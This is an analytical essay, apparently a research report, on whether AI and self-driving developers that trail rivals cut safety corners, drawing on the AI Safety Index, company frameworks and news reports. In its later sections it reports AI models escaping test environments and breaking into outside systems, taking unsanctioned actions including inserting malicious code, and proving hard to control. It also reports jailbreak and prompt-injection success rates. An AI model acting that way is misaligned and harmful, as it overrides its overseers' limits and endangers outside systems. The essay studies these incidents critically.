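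Well-documented late entrants that moved cautiously are harder to find. Aurora, which bought Uber's ATG, is one candidate. It began in 2017, eight years after Google's project, and concentrated on self-driving trucks. It postponed its first driverless service more than once, from a target of late 2023 to April 2025, and published a safety case, which is a structured argument for the safety of its trucks. A few weeks after the launch, Paccar, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer back in the driver's seat. Aurora did so, but said the observer was not necessary for safety.

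Aurora's apparent caution contrasts with ATG's behaviour, but it is a weaker counterexample than it first seems. Aurora started late in self-driving technology generally, but by 2025 no rival had a large lead over it in driverless trucking on public highways. Waymo had dropped its trucking project in 2023 to concentrate on taxis. Aurora could therefore delay without losing the market to a competitor. Delays can also have technical causes, and most of the evidence for Aurora's caution comes from the company itself.

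Cruise's attempt to restart is better evidence that a company can be far behind and still be careful. The Star describes how, in spring 2024, Cruise first sent out a few cars with human drivers, then began supervised tests with two safety drivers in each car. All three of its top executives had to agree before each further step. They said they were in no rush, although Waymo's lead was growing. Like ATG after the Tempe crash, Cruise had just learned how much an accident could hurt the company. But GM closed the robotaxi business before the end of the year, and another trailing company might conclude that it cannot be so patient.

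### What cases chosen for their disasters cannot show

| Case | Behind a rival? | Evidence of pressure? | Safeguard dropped because of it? | Did investigators make the link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Probably in technology, but not in San Francisco | Yes, to expand quickly | Not shown | No, Quinn Emanuel did not review the cars' safety |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, on one product | Yes, in Boeing's own records | Yes, at least the airspeed indicator | Yes, the House committee's staff did |
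| Tesla's robotaxis | Yes | No internal documents | Not shown | NHTSA opened an investigation in 2026 |
| Ford Pinto | Yes, in small cars | Yes, a short schedule | Disputed | Mainly a journalist, and scholars later disagreed |
| Challenger | No | Yes, to fly more often | Managers overruled the engineers, but not because of a rival's lead | Yes for schedule pressure, but not for a rival |
| Aurora | A late entrant, but not clearly behind in trucking | Some, from missed launch dates | No known example | No comparable investigation |

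The answer to all four questions is yes only for the 737 MAX. That one-in-six result cannot show how often being behind leads to harm, because the cases are not a random sample. Most were included because they ended in a disaster or a scandal.

Suppose 100 companies are behind a rival and 100 are ahead, and five in each group have a serious accident for reasons unrelated to competition. A researcher who studies only the five accidents among the trailing companies will find pressure to catch up in every one, because all 100 trailing companies felt it. The pattern would look convincing even though being behind made no difference. To see this, the researcher would also need to look at the 95 trailing companies that had no accident, and at the leaders.

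Those companies are much harder to study. Boeing's minutes became public because 346 people died, and Cruise's internal messages because its car dragged a woman along a street. A company that felt the same pressure and kept its safeguards has no reason to publish its managers' emails arguing about whether to keep them. Ford's partner Argo AI trailed Waymo, but still put two people in each test car after Uber had switched to one. It first announced tests without a safety driver in May 2022, a few months before it closed. Argo has attracted far less attention than Uber or Cruise, partly because it had no accident as serious as theirs.

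The case studies also leave out trailing companies that cut corners without a disaster, as ATG did for tens of thousands of loops around Tempe before its 2018 crash. If there are many such companies, looking only at disasters makes corner-cutting seem rarer than it is and more likely to end in harm.

A fairer test would choose companies before anyone knew how they would turn out. For example, a researcher could take every company with a permit to test driverless cars in California in a given year and record how far behind each one was, which safeguards it used and what happened over the next five years. Tesla's robotaxis are also useful because researchers can write down now what they expect from a company in Tesla's position and check later whether they were right.

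## Late entrants among frontier AI developers

The *AI Safety Index* avoids part of this selection problem because it includes developers based on their models' capability, not their accidents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, publishes it twice a year. In the summer 2026 edition, a panel of experts graded nine developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three highest grades, and they also have the strongest public models. The laggard claim predicts this pattern, but the grades mostly reflect what companies have published about their safety work, which can differ from how careful they are.

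### How the index grades developers

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to every company. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, each in the domains they knew best, and could decide how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers (3.0 for a B, 2.0 for a C), averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

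In the table, a safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. The table also includes Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, although the institute did not grade it.

| Developer | Started | Position | Safety framework | System cards | Outside testing before release | Grade |
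|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | At the frontier | Since 2023 | Usually at launch | UK government institute | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | At the frontier | Since 2023 | Usually at launch, but none for GPT-4.1 | US and UK government institutes, and several other groups | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | At the frontier | Since 2024 | About three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three outside firms | C (2.01) |
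| Meta | 2013, reorganised in 2025 | Behind | Since 2025 | Detailed safety report on Muse Spark | Several outside firms | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Months behind | None | Technical report with no risk tests | None | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2023 (Qwen models) | Months behind | None | No dangerous-capability tests | None known | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 2023 | Behind | Since 2025 | About six weeks late for Grok 4 | None stated | F (0.65) |
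| DeepSeek | 2023 | Months behind | None | Technical papers with no dangerous-capability tests | None known | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | 2023 | Behind | None | No dangerous-capability tests | None known | F (0.33) |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Months behind | None known | Technical report with tests of refusals | None known | Not graded |

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though describing the gap in months is only a rough measure.

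If grades were unrelated to position in the race, the three leaders would take the top three places only one time in 84. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, but differences in disclosure might. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor safety work from poor transparency, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

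One of the six domains covers information sharing directly. If it is left out and the other five letter grades are averaged, only Alibaba and Z.ai swap places in the ranking. But disclosure also affects the other domains, because reviewers can't give credit for tests they don't know about.

The domain on current harms depends least on disclosure, since it relies heavily on other organisations' safety benchmarks and reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- there, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and DeepSeek received a D-, and xAI and Mistral failed. So some trailing developers do much worse than the leaders on measured results, while others come close.

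The leaders' own grades are poor. None of the nine companies had paid independent experts to check its internal safety evaluations. None had run a controlled trial to measure how much its current flagship model helps people do something dangerous, although Anthropic had run one on an earlier model.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with companies that had a head start of several years. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, and the acquired company now calls itself SpaceXSI. Its record is the best fit among developers for the claim that laggards cut safety corners, but there are good reasons to doubt that being behind explains most of that record.

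In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) points out that the company had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its models' risks. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, then a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". In Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he concedes that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but says they at least did some testing and documented it. Marks worked for a competitor, but the missing card was a matter of public record.

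xAI published the card that August. Hurry is a weak explanation for the delay. If Hendrycks was right and xAI had already run the tests, writing up the results would have taken little time, and the staff who did it need not have held up the launch. It is more likely that the card was a low priority or that there was not much to report.

Shortly before Grok 4's launch, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The incident had more to do with the kind of chatbot Musk wanted than with a deadline. Users also found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

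The images Grok produced around the new year are a better example of catch-up pressure. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into Musk's social network, X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok then generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

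*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, who described a campaign to make Grok more popular. Musk promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", that tracked how long people talked to the chatbot. The company released flirtatious AI companions and stopped advising staff to skip sexual material when labelling training data. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals.

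Grok had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store, a sore spot for Musk according to the Post. In the first 19 days of January, its daily downloads were 72 per cent higher than in the same part of December, and it reached the top ten. Uber's ATG saved staff time when it dropped its second operators, but the change gave passengers no reason to prefer its cars. At xAI, by contrast, the lack of a safeguard may have attracted users, so the company had a commercial reason to keep going after the warnings.

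However, no published document shows an xAI manager giving a rival's lead as the reason for removing a particular safeguard. The Decoder reports complaints that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase", but it also cites one former employee who said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. A source told CNN, in a report that KEYT carried, that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. His opinions could explain much of the same behaviour, and xAI might have made the same decisions even if it had been ahead of its rivals.

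xAI has made some improvements. It published a card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, when it launched the model, and began recruiting more safety staff after the image scandal. The headline of Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, suggests that it continued this work in September. But the index's reviewers, whose evidence ended in early June, found no sign of a meaningful safety team, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Its card for Grok 4.1 reported that the model was more prone to deception and manipulation than Grok 4. The company's programme of rewards for people who find security flaws also excludes the behaviour of its models.

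Lawsuits may produce better evidence of xAI's motives, as Waymo's lawsuit did for Uber's. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). New Mexico has sued Musk and his companies over images of real children in the state. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state also accuses them of ignoring warnings from staff. Courts have not yet decided whether these allegations are true.

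### Meta

Meta set up its AI laboratory in 2013, before OpenAI existed, but by 2025 it had fallen behind. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers that April. Two months later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, moved the company's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and put Alexandr Wang in charge. Meta also bought 49 per cent of Wang's company, Scale AI, for about $14 billion.

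One lapse from just before the reorganisation has a fairly direct link to the fear of falling behind. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta had loosened its rules for companion chatbots, which would then hold sexual conversations even with accounts registered to children. According to employees, Zuckerberg had pushed for more engaging bots, saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out again. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. His remark was about social apps that had beaten Meta to young users, so it is weaker evidence about the race to build the most capable model.

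Meta's published safety work has improved since the reorganisation, and the company has risen from sixth place in the index to fourth. In its report on Muse Spark, the new division's first model, Meta classed the version without safeguards as high risk because the company could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Meta added safeguards before release and judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. It also gave outside testers a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, so they could see what the model was able to do.

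Meta, a trailing developer, was more careful on this point than OpenAI, a leader. Meta finished these outside tests before using the model widely inside the company, while OpenAI told the institute that its outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal use.

Meta's outside testing is less independent than it looks, because one of the testers was Scale AI, in which Meta holds a 49 per cent stake. Reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Even so, Meta and xAI were both behind and their records moved in opposite directions, so being behind does not by itself determine how careful a developer is.

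### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund in 2023 and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an updated version that September. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's refusals, the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

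These are large differences, but CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to win. It also ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, without any filters that DeepSeek uses in its app. A January 2025 test by the technology company Cisco makes the divide between leaders and laggards look less clear. Cisco's automated jailbreak worked on R1 with all 50 harmful prompts, but it also worked 86 per cent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26 per cent of the time on OpenAI's newer o1-preview.

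DeepSeek's own account is more favourable than CAISI's. In the version of its R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and similar to GPT-4o's, and said that adding a filter improved it. DeepSeek acknowledged that users could jailbreak R1 or remove its protections with further training. It had said little about safety in the January version and added more during peer review. The institute's staff later found no tests for dangerous capabilities in DeepSeek's publications on V4, released in April 2026.

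No known document links these gaps to an effort to catch up. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that China could not remain a follower forever, and named American chip restrictions as his main obstacle. His remarks are evidence of ambition, but not that it affected any safety decision.

DeepSeek seems to have put work into the restrictions its government demanded and less into preventing misuse, and a lack of time or skill does not explain that difference very well either. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. Some of this could come from their training text, but Chinese rules also require companies to control what their chatbots say about politics.

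There is less evidence about Moonshot. Its technical report on Kimi K2, published in July 2025, describes safety tests of whether the model refused harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. But in these tests Moonshot compared Kimi K2 only with other Chinese models, and did not measure how much the model could help someone build a weapon. CAISI also evaluated a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, but focused on its capabilities and political censorship. Neither source shows whether Moonshot is less careful than the leaders, or whether it left out further tests to save time.

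### Catching up by copying

A developer that is behind can save a great deal of work through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, many questions and records its answers, ideally with the reasoning, then trains its own model, the student, to produce the same text. It pays only for the answers and a much shorter period of training than the teacher's developer, which had to find out through long trial and error which ways of reasoning work.

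DeepSeek measured the advantage by training two copies of a medium-sized model from Alibaba. The copy trained by trial and error reached 47 per cent on a difficult American mathematics competition, while the copy trained on answers from DeepSeek's own R1 model scored 72.6 per cent.

American developers accuse Chinese ones of training on their models' outputs without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though it acknowledged that text it gathered from the web might include some.

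Anthropic warned that models built by distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging copying, but the way distillation works supports the warning. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems collected from another model, the new model gets no examples of when to refuse. The original model's developer may also run separate filters on users' requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. These protections are not part of the original model's answers, so a model trained on those answers cannot learn them.

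Distillation can even weaken safeguards that the student already had. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that further training on ordinary, harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. DeepSeek trained its smaller R1 models on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning problems, and skipped the final stage of training that it had used to make R1 itself more helpful and less harmful. It said it only wanted to demonstrate distillation.

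A company that trains its model on outputs from a rival's closed model probably can't rely on them to pass on the rival model's caution if they include no refusals. Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pass on a trait, such as a fondness for owls, to another model through data as unrelated as lists of numbers. But this worked reliably only when both models started from the same underlying model, which a company copying a rival's closed model does not have.

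A developer that distills another company's model can deliberately copy its safeguards too, by asking the model harmful questions and training its own model on the refusals. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had done something similar with censorship, using Claude to write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and other sensitive subjects. Distillation therefore makes both capabilities and safeguards cheaper to acquire. A late entrant that copies only the capabilities probably saves little money by leaving out the safeguards, so being behind is a poor excuse for doing so.

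### Anthropic as a late entrant

Anthropic is the most important counterexample to the claim that developers racing to catch up cut safety corners. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, six years after OpenAI and eleven after DeepMind, with safety as its stated purpose. It had a working version of Claude, its chatbot, in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back, saying it did not want to speed up the race. It released Claude in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT.

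That September Anthropic published its first safety framework, three months before OpenAI and eight months before Google DeepMind, although it had fewer customers and less money than either. Anthropic now has the highest grade in the index.

Anthropic could show some of this restraint because it was not far behind technically. Caution also helped it attract researchers and business customers, so safety may have helped it catch up. A late entrant can respond to a rival's lead by offering something safer, as long as customers or employees value safety enough. Musk chose a different way to stand out, offering a chatbot that would say things other chatbots refused to say.

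Anthropic moved from behind to the front with much of the same leadership, so it also offers a rough test of the catch-up claim. If being behind makes a company take more risks, Anthropic should have become more careful as it gained ground. The evidence is mixed. In 2026 it limited access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, which it could perhaps do because it was ahead. But it also weakened its earlier promise to pause development on its own if the risks became too great, and the index's reviewers sharply criticised that change.

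In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety concerns, while Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company. Anthropic explained its reasons in a 186-page report, and it may have been right. The effect of having a lead cannot be isolated here, because the models had also become much more dangerous since 2023 and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Still, these decisions give no sign that a lead is enough to make a company slow down.

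### Safety lapses at the leading labs

In the best-documented case of an AI developer hurrying its safety tests because of a rival, the developer was OpenAI, which was ahead at the time. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to upstage Google and had given safety staff nine days for their tests. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

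The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, while one person had had six months to test GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, which may explain part of the change. The newspaper's account relies on unnamed employees, as does much of the evidence about Uber's deadlines. It supports the race claim that competition makes even the leader less safe, and counts against the idea that the danger comes mainly from developers who are behind.

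OpenAI also dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). That July it disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left the models connected to the internet.

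Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one of the 19, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

Such counts do not show that leaders are more careless. The UK institute was testing these two companies' models, and a weaker model might fail to escape even from a badly built test environment. Leaders also disclose more of their mistakes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, reports a bug that let the training process see the model's private reasoning in 7.8 per cent of training episodes. A model that has been graded on its reasoning may learn to hide things there. Nobody outside Anthropic would have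 known about the bug if the company had not reported it, and a less open company could have had the same problem without appearing in any count.

By late 2026, worries at the leading companies went far beyond testing times. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

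Keeping these models unreleased is a limited form of caution. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In August it had disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased system called Model 2 for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The laggard claim concerns how careful developers are, which differs from how much danger they create. A careful company with an extremely capable model may pose a greater risk than a careless one with a much weaker model. Similarly, in the race that Fudenberg and Koh describe, only the leader can cause a disaster. But xAI's images show that a trailing developer can still harm many people in more ordinary ways.

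### Other explanations for the gap

Founders' views may explain the grades about as well as position in the race does. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to focus on safety, has the top grade, while Mistral, whose leaders play down the most extreme risks, has the lowest. Musk complicates this explanation, since he has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity. His objections to "woke" chatbots seem to have influenced Grok more than those warnings did.

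National rules also affect what companies publish. Chinese law requires developers to register their algorithms, label AI-generated content and assess the security of their services before launch. China has no binding national rule on the extreme risks that Western safety frameworks address. Because of these national differences, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, but a company that reports to its government and publishes little will still tend to get a low grade. American states and the European Union have begun to require more disclosure, so part of the leaders' advantage may come from the law.

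Several trailing developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral, let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Users can then retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so its developer benefits less from teaching it to refuse. Open weights can't explain the whole gap, because Muse Spark, Grok 4.1 and Alibaba's largest Qwen model are all closed and their developers still scored far below Google DeepMind. Releasing weights can also help a company that is behind win users, so adjusting for open weights would remove some of the effect of being behind, as adjusting for inexperience would in Uber's case.

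Leaders have more customers to pay for a large safety team. This could explain part of the difference for Mistral or Moonshot, but hardly for xAI, which spent billions of dollars on computing while two or three people worked on AI safety. More money does not necessarily relieve commercial pressure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both leaders trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Marks, who had called xAI reckless, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

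Nine companies are also too few to tell these explanations apart, particularly when three of the trailing ones work under the same Chinese rules. Only six of the nine are behind, and those further behind do not clearly get lower grades. When the institute chose its companies, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable, yet it scored higher than Mistral and only slightly lower than xAI.

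## How a trailing developer's choices change what leaders do

A careless developer with few users can do only limited harm by itself, but its carelessness matters much more if the leaders respond by lowering their own standards. The best-documented case of leaders responding to a challenger followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although it is not obvious who was leading at the time.

### Google's code red

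Google was ahead in research. Its staff published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, in 2017 and had built a capable chatbot by 2020. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives repeatedly refused to release it, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. OpenAI, a far smaller company, launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to the New York Times, OpenAI's staff had about two weeks to get it ready, partly because executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first.

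Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. In January 2023 the Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI products, and to speed up its fairness reviews. Bloomberg later interviewed 18 current and former employees and reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had told her staff that a product might launch with a fairness score of 80 or 85 per cent instead of 99, though child safety still required 100.

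Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement showed it making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Employees who tested Bard told colleagues it gave dangerous advice about scuba diving and landing a plane, and one begged the company not to launch it. Bloomberg reported that Gennai overruled her team's assessment that Bard was not ready. She replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and warnings. Bard opened to the public on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT.

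Google led in research but trailed in products, so its response shows both how a leader reacts to a challenger and how a company behaves when it has fallen behind. It is also unusually good evidence for the claim that developers cut safety corners to catch up, because Google held its chatbots back while it was ahead and released one quickly after it fell behind, using much the same technology.

Google had commercial as well as safety reasons for waiting to release a chatbot. A chatbot that answered questions directly might have reduced its search advertising revenue, and executives told staff in December 2022 that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. ChatGPT showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made things up, and some of what looks like Google lowering its standards may have been a reasonable response to that discovery.

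### Microsoft's dance

Microsoft was behind Google in search, where Bing had about 3 per cent of the market. On 7 February 2023 it added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to Bing. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was open about hoping to provoke Google, saying, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

The chatbot soon threatened some users and told a Times reporter to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, explaining that long conversations could confuse the system. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot so soon. The Times quoted an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about problems the company could fix later.

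ChatGPT explains only part of Microsoft's hurry. In October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, a Microsoft vice president told an ethics team that top executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly, according to a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft disbanded that team the following March, but said it was investing more in responsible AI overall. The early launch gained Microsoft little in search, where Bing's market share had risen by less than one percentage point by the end of 2023.

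In a similar episode, a trailing developer, DeepSeek, changed OpenAI's timetable by releasing R1 in January 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Six days later, OpenAI launched a research agent called deep research, and it published the system card about three weeks after that. OpenAI had presumably been working on the agent long before R1 appeared, and no public evidence shows that it skipped a test.

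### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Google and Microsoft made these decisions privately and under pressure. Leading AI developers have since written down in advance how a rival's conduct could affect their safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause, and The Decoder noted that it followed reports of shorter safety reviews at OpenAI. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it might adopt its protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit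 to following them unilaterally".

| Developer | Version | When rivals matter | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
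| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt some of its own | None listed with the clause |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | The industry's risk is high and rivals' models already pose much of it | Go ahead without meeting its industry-wide recommendations | Publish a comparison with rivals, and get approval from its board and an independent trust if the comparison plays a major role |

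Anthropic's version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also appears to be in force. Constantin (2026) reported in August that a replacement was on the way (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But OpenAI still applied the old version on 1 September, when it classed its Astra model as having critical hacking ability (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, issued in September 2025, may word the point differently.

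OpenAI's conditions are the most specific, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

Anthropic's policy has come to depend more on what rivals do. In 2023 the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, with an exception for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The February 2026 rewrite moved this reasoning from the footnote to the introduction. The promise to pause was easier to make in 2023, when Anthropic's models were far from the thresholds.

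### How one careless release could spread

Suppose three developers have models that are equally able to help someone make a biological weapon, and an expert would need 100 hours to get around each model's safeguards. The developer with the fewest customers wants to launch its next model early, so it releases the model with safeguards that an expert could get around in only 40 hours.

A leader with a clause like OpenAI's confirms this and announces a change. It then cuts its safeguards to 50 hours, which also lets it launch sooner. The other leader cuts its own to 45. The trailing developer has now lost the advantage it gained, so it cuts its safeguards to 20 hours, and the leaders can then cut theirs to 25.

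Each leader could say it had kept to its policy. An attacker will choose the easiest model, so while one model takes 40 hours to defeat, weakening another's safeguards so that it takes 50 hours instead of 100 adds little risk directly. The danger comes from the trailing developer's next cut, which the leaders' cuts encouraged. A leader that considers only the effect of its own safeguards will miss that risk. OpenAI's condition refers to the overall risk of severe harm, so a strict reading would require OpenAI to consider how rivals will respond.

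Trailing developers usually have weaker models, which should stop the spiral. If an attacker would have a 1 per cent chance of success with the trailing developer's model and a 5 per cent chance with the leader's, weakening the leader's safeguards could make a successful attack up to five times as likely. A leader applying OpenAI's conditions honestly could not cite the trailing developer's model as a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

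The argument is also much weaker for accidents than for misuse. An attacker needs only one model with weak safeguards, but every model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate danger. Suppose a careless rival has a 10 per cent chance of building a model that escapes and causes a disaster, and a careful leader has a 1 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 10.9 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.99). If the leader becomes as careless as the rival, it rises to 19 per cent. That increase of 8.1 percentage points is nearly as large as the 9 points the leader's carelessness would add if there were no rival, so the rival's carelessness is almost no excuse for the leader's.

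A minimum standard that does not depend on what rivals do would also stop the spiral. Anthropic has one for the biological weapons in this example, where it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections regardless of other developers. But it can rewrite the policy, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

Anthropic separately promises that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, it will match its competitors' safety measures, delaying its own models if necessary. This promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show it has catastrophic risk under control. One careless developer at that level would therefore release Anthropic from the promise, however careful the rest were. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in situations its commitments do not cover.

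### The argument from less careful competitors

Anthropic defends its rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

Anthropic's history gives the argument some support. The company held back its first chatbot in 2022, but the release of ChatGPT started a race anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at roughly six months in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. The delay may have postponed the race a little, but Anthropic lost the chance to be first, and the delay did not change how Google or Microsoft behaved.

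One objection to this argument is that every developer can make it. OpenAI can point to xAI, xAI to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek to American developers, and each may sincerely believe it is the most responsible of the group. The argument also assumes that a developer's choices don't affect how fast its rivals move. A commenter in *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* thinks Anthropic's presence puts some extra pressure on OpenAI to release products with less care. The commenter reasons that without this pressure, even a company that ignores catastrophic risk would delay a launch to fix ordinary bugs.

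Whether a careful developer reduces the risk of catastrophe by joining a race depends on how much its entry makes developers hurry. Suppose a careless developer working alone would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful one with a 10 per cent chance joins in and is equally likely to finish first. If neither hurries, the average risk falls to 20 per cent. If competition adds ten percentage points to each developer's risk, the average is 30 per cent again, the same as if the careful developer had stayed out. If competition adds more than that, staying out would have been safer.

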